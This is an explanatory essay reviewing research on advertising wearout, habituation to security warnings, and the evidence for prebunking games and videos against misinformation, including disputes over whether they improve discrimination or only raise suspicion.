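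Most of this evidence comes from Google's own staff and data. An experiment on another search engine suggests that more advertisements don't always put people off. For two months in 2017, the company running that search engine showed fewer prominent advertisements to half of nearly 3 million users, according to *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*, an article from Stanford's business school. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reduction was 17% and that users who saw more advertisements were more satisfied. This fits Google's results if the extra advertisements were good ones.

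Three months may also be too short for some kinds of adjustment. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, starting the day they join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in one week of 2022, users who got ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't. We can't tell how much of that difference is learned, because the two groups were still seeing different pages when the researchers measured them, and there was no post-period to separate learning from the immediate effect of the ads.

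The music service Pandora varied its number of audio ads for 21 months. By the end, the number of ads affected listening time three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested. About two-fifths of the lost listening came from people who had stopped using Pandora by the last month, according to the results Gwern quotes.

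## Wearout of commercials and security warnings

*Wearout* is the point after which showing the same message again no longer helps its sender, or does harm. Clicks on a banner fall from one showing to the next, but much of that fall could occur because the interested people have already clicked, rather than because of wearout. Studies of commercials mostly avoid this problem by asking people what they remember and how much they like the product.

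### Why liking rises and then falls

Most accounts of wearout start from a two-factor theory that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne set out in 1970. A new message takes some effort to follow. Repetition makes it familiar, which tends to make people like it more, but repetition also bores them. The gain in familiarity shrinks with each showing while the boredom keeps building, so eventually another showing makes people like the message less. A graph of liking against the number of showings therefore looks like an upside-down U.

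In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played people a persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose and then fell, whichever side the message took. In a second experiment, people also listed their thoughts. Counter-arguments first decreased and then increased, while thoughts about other things increased throughout. Memory didn't explain the change, since people who recalled more of the arguments were no more likely to agree with them. According to the summary in *Repeated Messages*, a few repetitions give listeners time to see the force of an argument. After that, tedium or *reactance*, the urge to push back against pressure, seems to make them look for faults.

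Hearing an argument five times gives someone no more evidence about whether it is true than hearing it twice. Repetition makes sound advice tedious too, so looking for faults in a repeated message is not necessarily healthy resistance.

In an experiment by the communication researcher Thomas Koch, repeated statements at first became more credible, which psychologists call the truth effect. With too much repetition, people began to see it as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the source less. Friestad and Wright described the same change of meaning, but here frequency alone caused it. An honest health campaign that repeats itself could lose trust in the same way.

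Other experiments suggest that repetition makes people less critical. Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe work by Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who gave people a message opposing government controls on industry meant to limit acid rain. People processed the message less analytically if they had encountered it before. If people scrutinize familiar arguments less, repetition may help weak arguments most.

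The effect also depends on people's initial views. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* summarises a 2023 study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive to those who were favourable to begin with and less persuasive to the rest. Wearout may therefore mostly protect people from messages they would have resisted anyway.

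### How many showings it takes

*Advertising Repetition* (Schmidt and Eisend, 2015), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many studies, found that attitudes in experiments were most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall of the advertising rose in a straight line and had not levelled off by the eighth exposure. Cacioppo and Petty's listeners had already become less favourable by the fifth, perhaps because a long argument is more tiring to hear again than a short commercial.

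People in experiments usually have to watch the commercials, so the figure of ten exposures may not apply to ordinary viewing. WARC, a trade publication, reports on research by Burton, Gollins and colleagues, who think the usual plan of three to ten exposures is out of date, partly because people now use so many media. Kantar's *The wear in debate is wearing us out* reports that some commercials don't wear out at all, based on about 20 years of tracking commercials in use. Kantar sells such tracking, and advertisers have reasons to like that finding.

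How well people remember a brand after heavy repetition seems to depend on whether they keep paying attention. Craig, Sternthal and Leavitt (1976), in *Advertising wearout*, showed people print advertisements very many times and reproduced the decline in brand-name recall that others had observed in natural settings. When they controlled for inattention and reactance in a second experiment, the decline disappeared. People who had seen the most repetitions remembered the brand names at least as persistently as those who had seen fewer.

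So people may protect themselves from a repeated advertisement largely by not reading it, which an evaluator paid to read every answer closely can't do.

### Annoyance fades faster than memory

Even people who are sick of a commercial may end up preferring the brand. *Ad wearout wearout* (Kronrod and Huber, 2019) reports a field study in which people were more annoyed with a more frequently advertised brand while the advertising was running, but preferred that brand several weeks later. Because a brand that advertises more may also differ in other ways, Kronrod and Huber also ran an online experiment that measured preference at four points in time, and they found the same reversal. Annoyance with the repetition faded quickly, while people's memory of the brand lasted longer.

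To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose preference equals familiarity minus annoyance. Familiarity halves every 16 weeks and annoyance halves every two. A light campaign leaves people with 6 points of familiarity and 3 of annoyance, and a heavy one leaves them with 10 and 12.

| Weeks after the campaign | Familiarity, heavy campaign | Annoyance, heavy campaign | Preference, heavy campaign | Preference, light campaign |
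|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

If A is the extra annoyance from the heavy campaign, F the extra familiarity, and a and f their half-lives, the heavy campaign overtakes the light one after

t = log₂(A/F) / (1/a − 1/f)

Here A is 9 and F is 4, so t is about 2.7 weeks. Doubling the extra annoyance would delay the reversal by only another 2.3 weeks. In this model the reversal eventually comes whenever the heavy campaign adds some familiarity and annoyance fades faster than familiarity. But real people may also decide, while annoyed, never to buy the brand, and that decision could outlast the annoyance.

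Irritation is therefore weak evidence of lasting resistance. Complaints and skipped commercials during a campaign show that people dislike the repetition, but a month later the same people may recognise the brand in a shop and have forgotten why it irritated them.

An advertiser who surveys people during a heavy campaign may miss a later gain, whereas Google could miss a later loss in its two-week tests. One likely reason for the difference is that people learn something about advertisements when a link leads to a useless page, but learn nothing new about the product from the tenth showing of a commercial. However, Kronrod and Huber measured preference, which doesn't always lead to a purchase.

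### New versions of the same advertisement

Advertisers can change a commercial instead of waiting for boredom with it to pass. *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (Schumann, Petty and Clemons, 1990) describes an experiment from 1969 in which viewers pressed a foot pedal to keep the picture clear. The researchers took frequent pressing as a sign of interest. Interest fell rapidly after six showings of one commercial, but it did not fall significantly when viewers saw six different commercials for the same product.

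Schumann and colleagues then tested variation with advertisements for a fictional pen, the Omega 3. In their first experiment, 294 students watched a slide show with a soundtrack that included one, four or eight advertisements for the pen among advertisements for other products. Some students saw the same pen advertisement each time, while others saw versions that differed in endorser, layout, typeface and wording but made the same six arguments.

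Varying the look of the advertisement helped only with students who had little reason to think about pens, because they expected a mouthwash as their free gift. On a scale from −4 to 4, these students rated the pen 0.93 after four identical advertisements and 2.10 after four different ones. The second rating was about the same as after a single advertisement. After eight advertisements, the ratings were 1.03 for identical ones and 1.38 for different ones, and the benefit of variety had gone. Students may have tired of the theme, since all eight versions showed someone from a different walk of life endorsing the pen.

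Students who expected to choose a free pen responded to new arguments instead. In a second experiment, with 200 students, the advertisements all looked alike, but some students saw a new pair of arguments each time and others saw the same pair. Among those expecting a pen, students who saw three advertisements with new arguments rated the campaign at 1.15, against −1.05 for those who saw the same pair three times. The effect on how much they liked the pen was weaker and only marginally significant, and after five exposures new arguments made no difference.

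The students saw all of this in one sitting, which is harsher than a real campaign with days between showings. A later experiment tested whether varying the appearance of security warnings delays wearout over several weeks of ordinary phone use.

### Security warnings

Defences also weaken over time. Inoculation fades, and people stop heeding security warnings as they see more of them. A security warning is normally an honest message that a browser or phone shows before someone takes a risky step. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier experiments on this loss of attention. In one, people clicked rapidly through the same dialog box many times, and only 14% noticed at once when its contents changed. In another, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

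Most of that work used single sessions, so it couldn't show whether attention recovers between days. Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day, the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe the warnings were. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four styles each day: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in.

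People's gaze rested on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. These fixations fell by about 0.25 with each repetition within a day, so the fourth showing got about 0.76 fewer than the first. Overnight, people regained 0.37, roughly half of that loss. The net loss was therefore about 0.4 a day, or 1.6 between the first day and the fifth, close to the observed drop of 1.75. When the warning's style changed, fixations declined about a third more slowly within a day and a fifth more slowly over the week.

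The scanner experiment measured attention, but its participants made no decisions about a real risk. Vance and colleagues therefore asked students to install apps on their own phones for three weeks. Each weekday, the students chose, installed and ranked three of ten little-known apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers told students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Every student had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before starting.

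The analysis covered 102 students who took part on at least seven days. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed every time for the other 47, and the researchers introduced a new set of four styles for the changing warning every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, students with the unchanging warning refused 55%, and those with the changing one refused 76%.

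The statistical model behind these results also gives a half-life for the odds of refusal, which are the chance that a student refuses a risky app divided by the chance that they install it. A refusal rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1. With the unchanging warning, the odds halved about every 26 warnings, or five to six working days at the average of 4.7 warnings a day. With the warning whose look changed, they still halved, but only about every 58 warnings, or 12 working days.

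The students still cared about the risks at the end, when they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. Habituation may not explain the whole decline, though. Refusing an app meant having to find another one, and students could have learned that ignoring warnings was safe, because nobody who did so lost any photos. But both groups faced these same conditions, so they can't easily explain why the groups ended 21 percentage points apart.

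The researchers analysed only the apps with risky permissions, so the study gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. Students who saw the changing warning may have refused more harmless apps as well. A warning without a fixed look might also be easier for a fraudster to imitate.

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animated images. After each picture, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Each person also got one unexpected message, usually a realistic imitation of a Firefox security message. It came either after the first picture, before any notifications, or after the 15th, when the person had dismissed 14 notifications.

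People who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to choose the safer option. The effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notifications. Some people saw a picture of a duck instead, which looked like nothing else in the task, and this comparison ruled out tiredness as the explanation. So in about five minutes, people had learned to dismiss a kind of box, even when it could protect them.

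A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning study that also found this carry-over. Because it happens unconsciously, it may affect even people who can tell a security warning from an ordinary notification when they think about it. Software makers can reduce it by making warnings look different from ordinary notifications or require a different response.

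That is harder when many companies compete for the same person's attention. An analysis of 40,191 Android users found that they received an average of 26 notifications a day. As with misleading advertisements, a company that sends one more notification bears little of the harm it causes.

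## Prebunking games and videos against misinformation

Security warnings appear at the moment of risk, but many people have stopped reading them. Inoculation comes earlier, in the hope that people will later recognise manipulation unprompted.

### From one claim to many techniques

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire tried to protect college students' belief in what he called cultural truisms, ideas so widely accepted that hardly anyone has heard them disputed. One was that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire likened such a belief to an animal raised in a germ-free room, which looks healthy but has no resistance to disease. Some students read arguments for the truism, while others read a few objections to it, each with a refutation. The students who had read the objections generally held on to the belief better than the others when they later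 faced a stronger attack on it.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, describe two parts of the method. *Threat* is the sense that somebody may try to manipulate you, which gives you a reason to prepare. *Refutational pre-emption* means seeing a weakened example of the attack with an answer to it. Suppose a town council expects a rumour that the tap water makes children ill. It could send parents a leaflet that warns them somebody may try to frighten them, quotes a weak version of the rumour, and points out that the laboratory cited in the rumour doesn't exist.

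Such a leaflet protects people against only one rumour, which the council has to anticipate. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden therefore tried to teach the techniques that many false stories share, hoping for what they called a "broad-spectrum vaccine against misinformation".

Someone who has learned to look out for emotional language will also apply the lesson to honest news, which is often emotional too. McGuire didn't have this difficulty because his students only had to keep a belief they already held, so any resistance counted as success.

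### What players and viewers do

*Bad News*, a free browser game by Roozenbeek and van der Linden, casts the player as a producer of fake news. The player chooses which stories to post and watches meters for followers and credibility. The game ends if credibility drops to zero. Players earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game rewards them for using these techniques and prompts them if they hold back. It takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. A related five-minute game, *Go Viral!*, covers three techniques used in false stories about COVID-19.

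In a typical experiment, people first rate the reliability of headlines or tweets on a scale from 1 to 7. Some then play *Bad News* while a control group plays Tetris or does nothing, and afterwards everyone rates the same or similar items.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short videos, each about one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, scapegoating, personal attacks, and false dichotomies, which present two options as the only ones. In six randomised experiments with a total of 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and more confident in doing so. They also became better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones and at deciding what to share.

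### Field studies on YouTube and Instagram

The same researchers then showed prebunking videos as YouTube ads to Americans who watched political news. Within 24 hours, they quizzed viewers on which manipulation technique a headline used. Of the 22,632 people in the study, those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than those who hadn't. Google has since shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people.

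In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) tested a 19-second video on Instagram. It warned of emotional manipulation and gave a made-up example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025 the video reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The 45,285 who watched at least half of it formed the treatment group. Users born in April, July or October didn't get the video and formed the control group.

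Between one and ten days later, people in both groups saw a fictitious headline and chose whether to label it fearmongering, the correct answer, or a false dilemma. In each group 403 people answered, and 59.6% of the treatment group got it right, compared with 38.2% of the control group, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 28). When the researchers polled both groups again five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, a difference of 22 points.

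These are large differences for a 19-second video, but the question only tests whether people can name the technique the video was about. The study included no honest headline for comparison, so it gives a hit rate but no false alarm rate. The control group also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so many people must have been drawn to the wrong label. A video about frightening headlines could correct that mistake without making anyone better at spotting manipulation.

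The groups also differed in more than the video. Birth months are close to random, but the treatment group contained only people who had watched at least half of an advertisement that 88% of users skipped or left early. They were probably more interested in the subject from the start. They clicked about three times as often as the control group on a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%), perhaps because the video made them curious or because curious people watch such videos. Fewer than 1% of each group answered the first poll.

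The second poll almost certainly reached different people from the first. Both groups scored about six points higher in July than in February, even though the control group had not seen the video, so a different sort of user may have answered. The poll is good evidence that the two groups still differed after five months, but weaker evidence that the video caused the difference. Google's Jigsaw unit paid for the study, and three of its five authors work for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign.

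Quiz takers are also told to look for manipulation, unlike people scrolling through an ordinary feed. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people use the lesson without being prompted, and found a limited effect. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result in a simulated feed containing real misinformation posts. Among their 2,430 British participants, inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labelling them false did.

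### How more suspicion can look like learning

The first evaluation of *Bad News* used a survey built into the game. Players rated three fake items and two true ones before and after playing. Their ratings of the fake items fell clearly, while their ratings of the true items hardly changed. Roozenbeek and van der Linden took this as a sign that the game had taught people to recognise misinformation.

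A threshold shift alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the two bell curves from signal detection theory are centred 2 standard deviations apart, at 0 for honest items and 2 for fakes. Someone who calls an item fake only if its impression of fakeness exceeds 2.0 catches 50% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest items. If they lower the threshold to 1.5, they catch 69% of the fakes and wrongly reject 7% of the honest items. The share of fakes caught rises by 19 points, and the share of honest items rejected rises by less than 5. Subtracting the second increase from the first would suggest a clear improvement, although the person is no better at telling fakes from honest items.

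Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, avoided this problem by using the area under the ROC curve. They re-analysed five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, with 17,867 participants in eight groups of players and five control groups. The table gives some of their results. Suspicion is an index from −1 to 1, and higher numbers mean a greater readiness to call news fake.

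| Group | Area before | Area after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in the game's own survey (13,564) | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2020 experiment, players (96) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 2020 experiment, control group (102) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 2021 experiment, players (58) | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2021 experiment, control group (60) | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

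In most cases players became more suspicious of all news, and their ability to tell true from false hardly changed. The survey's rise from 0.88 to 0.91 is statistically clear but small, and the choice of news items makes it hard to interpret. According to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, the true items were widely reported stories that players already rated close to the top of the scale, and the researchers had invented the fake ones.

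Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider several reasons why players might become more suspicious. The game may remind them that much of what they read is untrustworthy. It may also teach them to recognise techniques, such as loaded words, that honest newspapers use too. That is a real skill, but a poor guide to whether a story is true. The tests could also contribute, because many contained far more fake items than true ones, and people who notice this while answering have good reason to say "fake" more often the second time. That can't explain the result for *Go Viral!*, whose test had equal numbers of both.

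*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) combines results from four teams of students in Canada who repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true items than the original had. Among the 353 participants, playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. All four teams replicated the original finding about false tweets, but the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, didn't change.

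An experiment with 1,002 people in India had looked like an exception because discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But every participant judged the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, giving half of them the sets in reverse order, and found no significant change in either discrimination or suspicion.

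### Two larger analyses that disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, came to the opposite conclusion. They combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. The team includes van der Linden, who co-created *Bad News*, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked on the 2022 videos. Stafford points out that all the data came from the team's own extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake items that were unrealistically obvious, including more experiments with the same flaw would not remove it.

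That objection doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who had no part in designing the games, also relied on experiments by this group. Their figures are consistent with a real effect. The area under the curve rose by about 0.02 on average in the eight groups of players, falling in none of them, and barely changed in the five control groups. A rise of 0.02 means that someone shown a random true item and a random fake one will rate the true one as more reliable in two more cases out of a hundred. Small experiments analysed one at a time will usually miss an improvement of that size, while a model that pools dozens of them can detect it. But pooling can't show whether the gain comes from learning or from easier items in the second test, as seems to have happened in one of the eight groups.

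The third analysis, a preprint titled *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no experiment tested against each other. It reports that inoculation made people more inclined to call items false but did not improve their ability to tell true items from false ones.

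Much less of the evidence concerns inoculation than the total of 30,530 suggests. Of the 19,260 people in the main analysis, only 729 had received inoculation, while 5,015 had received general media literacy training. The estimated effect of inoculation on d′, the measure of discrimination, was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.127 to 0.144. For someone who starts with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting items, the top of that interval would mean sorting 71.6% of items correctly instead of 69.1%, so the analysis can't rule out a small benefit. The threshold moved by 0.10, which for the same person would mean wrongly rejecting 35% of honest items instead of 31%.

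The preprint also treats people's ratings differently, splitting each scale in the middle to get yes-or-no answers. It discarded any answers that fell on a scale's midpoint, and over a quarter of the participants dropped out of the analysis because of missing values. A reader who moves a doubtful story from 4 to 2 on a seven-point scale may have learned something, but this method loses the change. The area under the ROC curve, by contrast, uses every step of the scale.

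Some larger reviews can't settle the question because of what they measure. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 people and reports that inoculation lowers the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations, but greater suspicion of everything would do the same. Lu and colleagues included real information and found that the difference between belief in real and false items grew by 0.20, though a shift in people's threshold for believing any item can produce such a gain by itself. Their more telling result is that people found real information more credible after inoculation, also by 0.20. If that result holds up, greater suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

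### What would settle it

The choice of honest items probably matters more than the statistical model. Suppose the fake posts in a test use frightening language and the honest ones are calm. Someone who has learned to reject frightening language will sort them almost perfectly. The same person will do much worse with real news, where an accurate report of a flood may be frightening and an invented cure may sound calm. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that content can be emotional without being misleading, but argue that people still benefit from noticing when someone is trying to influence their emotions.

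A decisive experiment would therefore use many true and false items that people really encounter, including alarming true stories and sober false ones. It would assign people at random, vary which items come first, and keep everyone in the analysis whether or not they finished the video. Ideally, critics and supporters would agree on the items beforehand. An earlier experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and others came closer to this than most, with a larger set of true and fake items that had circulated online. In that experiment, *Bad News* had no effect on how well people told true items from fake ones or on how suspicious they were.

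Pfänder and Altay, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, have preregistered a further analysis of individual data to test whether such interventions improve discrimination or only make people more sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results on people's untrained judgement from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Training that adds suspicion would therefore increase their existing tendency to err towards scepticism.

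Some evidence suggests that feedback can limit the rise in suspicion. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that tell players whether their judgements are right. In one of their experiments, with 2,558 people, suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations after the game alone and by 0.16 after the game with feedback. Discrimination improved by only 0.06 with feedback, and not at all without it. In the network meta-analysis, paying people for correct answers worked better than any lesson. It raised d′ by about 0.20 without changing the threshold, so some people who misjudge news may already have the skill but lack a reason to use it.

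### How long the protection lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 people. Prebunking texts and videos could protect people for a month, while the protection from games seemed to fade sooner. Lewandowsky, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the effects were nearly the same for all three formats, though he may have meant their initial strength.

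How well people remembered the lesson was a leading predictor of how long it protected them. A short lesson on one technique protected people for longer than a broader one on several, apparently because it was easier to remember. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson also strengthened its protection as it faded.

Testing people can also act as a booster. In experiments published in 2021, Maertens and others had people play *Bad News* and then tested them at regular intervals. The effect on their ratings of fake news lasted at least three months. In a second experiment without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. Each test makes people recall the lesson and practise using it, so even a single test right after the game may make the protection look more durable than it would be for somebody who plays once and is never tested. This is much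 less of a problem for the five-month result from Instagram, because the people who answered in July had probably not taken the first quiz.

The lasting effect of the game in the first of those 2021 experiments seems to have been mostly suspicion. The table above shows this experiment's results, with the "after" figures averaged over all the later tests. The players' discrimination between real and fake news was the same as before the game, but their readiness to call news fake had risen far more than the control group's.

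The network meta-analysis reports in its summary that discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but the preprint's supplement shows that untreated people also improved, by 0.18 in d′ at four weeks. Relative to them, inoculated people did 0.22 worse at four weeks than immediately after the lesson. Differences between the experiments that tested people at each point may explain some of this decline, but the results don't support the idea that the benefit grows with time.

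How often people would need a booster depends on the half-life. If protection halves every h months and a booster restores it fully every T months, the average level, as a share of the starting level, is

h / (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

If protection had a half-life of one month, a figure chosen only for illustration, monthly boosters would keep average protection at 72% of its initial strength and quarterly ones at 42%. Cost need not be an obstacle, since at $8.25 per thousand showings, the Instagram campaign comes to about $7,300, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half the video. But a booster is also a repeated advertisement, which people can learn to skip. If the lesson mainly makes them suspicious, each repetition will also renew their distrust of honest news.

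## Whether learning one manipulation technique protects against another

Prebunking games and videos teach people to recognize manipulation techniques because false claims are endless, while the techniques that make them convincing are supposed to be few. People who know the techniques should then resist false claims that nobody has invented yet.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, offer some support for the idea that there are few manipulation techniques. They had a language model list the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in 51 languages. They then sorted some 28,000 tactic descriptions into 48 strategies and 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, fear and group identity. The 13 groups cover more than 99.9% of the claims, and similar combinations of them recur across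 languages. But the groups are very broad. Emotional appeals alone appear in about 65% of the claims, and they must appear in many honest messages too.

Whether knowing the techniques protects people depends on how new the manipulation is to them. Suppose a company sells kettle filters, and its customers have had a lesson on emotional language. In a *new-example test*, they see an unfamiliar message that uses the technique they were taught, such as "Terrifying sludge found in family kettles". In a *new-technique test*, the message uses a trick the lesson left out, such as an invented professor who recommends the filter. In an *evasion test*, the writer knows the lesson and avoids everything in it. "Nine in ten customers who wrote to us said their tea tasted better" is calm and may be true, but it leaves out everyone who didn't write.

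In Popular Science's *These psychologists found a better way to teach people to spot misinformation*, Roozenbeek said that people who can recognise a false dichotomy in unfamiliar content are "more resilient to any use of that particular manipulation technique". That aim covers only new examples of the same technique, while the hoped-for "broad-spectrum vaccine" would also have to protect against other techniques.

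### New examples of a taught technique

Most prebunking experiments, including the Instagram quiz, are new-example tests, and many use posts the researchers wrote. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) used real posts. In its experiment, which had no control group, 1,216 people rated the same nine posts for reliability on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after playing *Bad News*. Six posts each used one of the game's techniques, one was a false post about the coronavirus and two were honest news. The average rating of the seven false posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22, or 0.37 standard deviations, and the average for the two honest posts fell from 5.35 to 5.18.

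A familiar technique may also appear in an unfamiliar subject. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, warned people about the fake experts in tobacco advertising and found that the warning protected them against fake experts on climate change. Schmid-Petri and Bürger repeated the experiment in 2021 but could not reproduce the findings. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, however, found that one general video about flawed arguments protected people against disinformation from both of these opposed camps. *Beyond Belief* found that changing the topic did not consistently worsen results, but it tested language models, not people.

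In a test with false claims written by AI, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. The full briefing described the 13 groups of strategies, gave people three claims to practise on and reminded them that persuasive wording doesn't prove a claim false. Each person then rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap between the average ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider after the full briefing than with no briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap was 0.42 points wider (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for topics that people called unfamiliar and hardly changed for familiar ones.

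Belief in the true claims was the same with every briefing, so the full briefing didn't just make people more suspicious in general. But people may not have used the strategies much. Only 4.1% of their explanations for their ratings of false claims named a taught strategy, compared with 1.3% among people who had no briefing. People reported their familiarity with each topic after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.

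These experiments ask people to judge each message, but Wang and colleagues let people scroll through a simulated feed and choose what to like or share, with a 90-second video on emotional manipulation partway through. The video reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts by 0.16 standard deviations when the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. It had no significant effect on sharing emotional posts when the feed also contained other kinds of manipulation, or when the feed consisted of real tweets. So a lesson can fail to reduce sharing even of posts that use the technique it teaches if other content distracts people.

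*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. They became better at telling true from false only if they also got a prompt to think about accuracy.

### Techniques the lesson left out

Psychologists were studying *cross-protection*, in which a lesson about one subject also protects people's attitudes on another, before there were games about fake news. In *Inoculation's efficacy with young adults' risky behaviors*, Parker, Ivanov and Compton (2012) gave young adults a message meant to help them resist pressure to have unprotected sex. It also protected their attitudes to binge drinking, though they had received no message about that. The 120 participants' attitudes on the two subjects were closely related from the start, with a correlation of 0.53, so strengthening one may have directly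 strengthened the other.

*Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports a similar experiment with 118 people. After an inoculation message on one topic, they read attacks on their views about three related topics. Their attitudes changed less than the control group's on two of the three. They also produced more counter-arguments, which seems to be the main reason for the protection. People in the habit of arguing back may also resist good evidence, but neither experiment measured this. Both experiments also varied the topic rather than the method of persuasion, so they don't test whether learning one technique protects against another.

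The *transfer ratio* expresses how much of a lesson's benefit carries over:

T = gain on untaught techniques / gain on taught techniques

If the experiment has a control group, that group's change is subtracted from both gains. If T is 0, the lesson protects people only against the techniques it covered, and if T is 1, it protects them equally against the others. If T is 0.3, a lesson that lowers belief in messages using the taught techniques by 10 percentage points lowers belief in messages using untaught ones by 3 points.

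Roozenbeek and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate. In a second experiment, 968 players of *Bad News* rated the accuracy of headlines that didn't explicitly use any of the game's techniques. Each player saw four true and four false headlines before the game and a different set of eight afterwards, and about half the players saw the two sets in reverse order.

| Measure | Taught techniques | No taught technique | Transfer ratio |
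|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ratings of false items, in scale points | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, in standard deviations | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Growth of the gap between true and false items, in scale points | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| The same, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Ratings of false items suggest that a little under a third of the effect carried over to untaught techniques. The gap between true and false items gives a much higher ratio, 0.67, because honest posts also lost credibility in the first experiment, which cancelled about half the gain on the taught techniques. The higher ratio is also very imprecise, since sampling error alone makes it compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 1.8.

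The two experiments also used different items, and participants were asked about reliability in one and accuracy in the other. The fall in the second experiment came entirely from one set of false headlines, which players rated 2.66 before the game and 2.41 after it. Ratings of the other set rose from 2.36 to 2.40.

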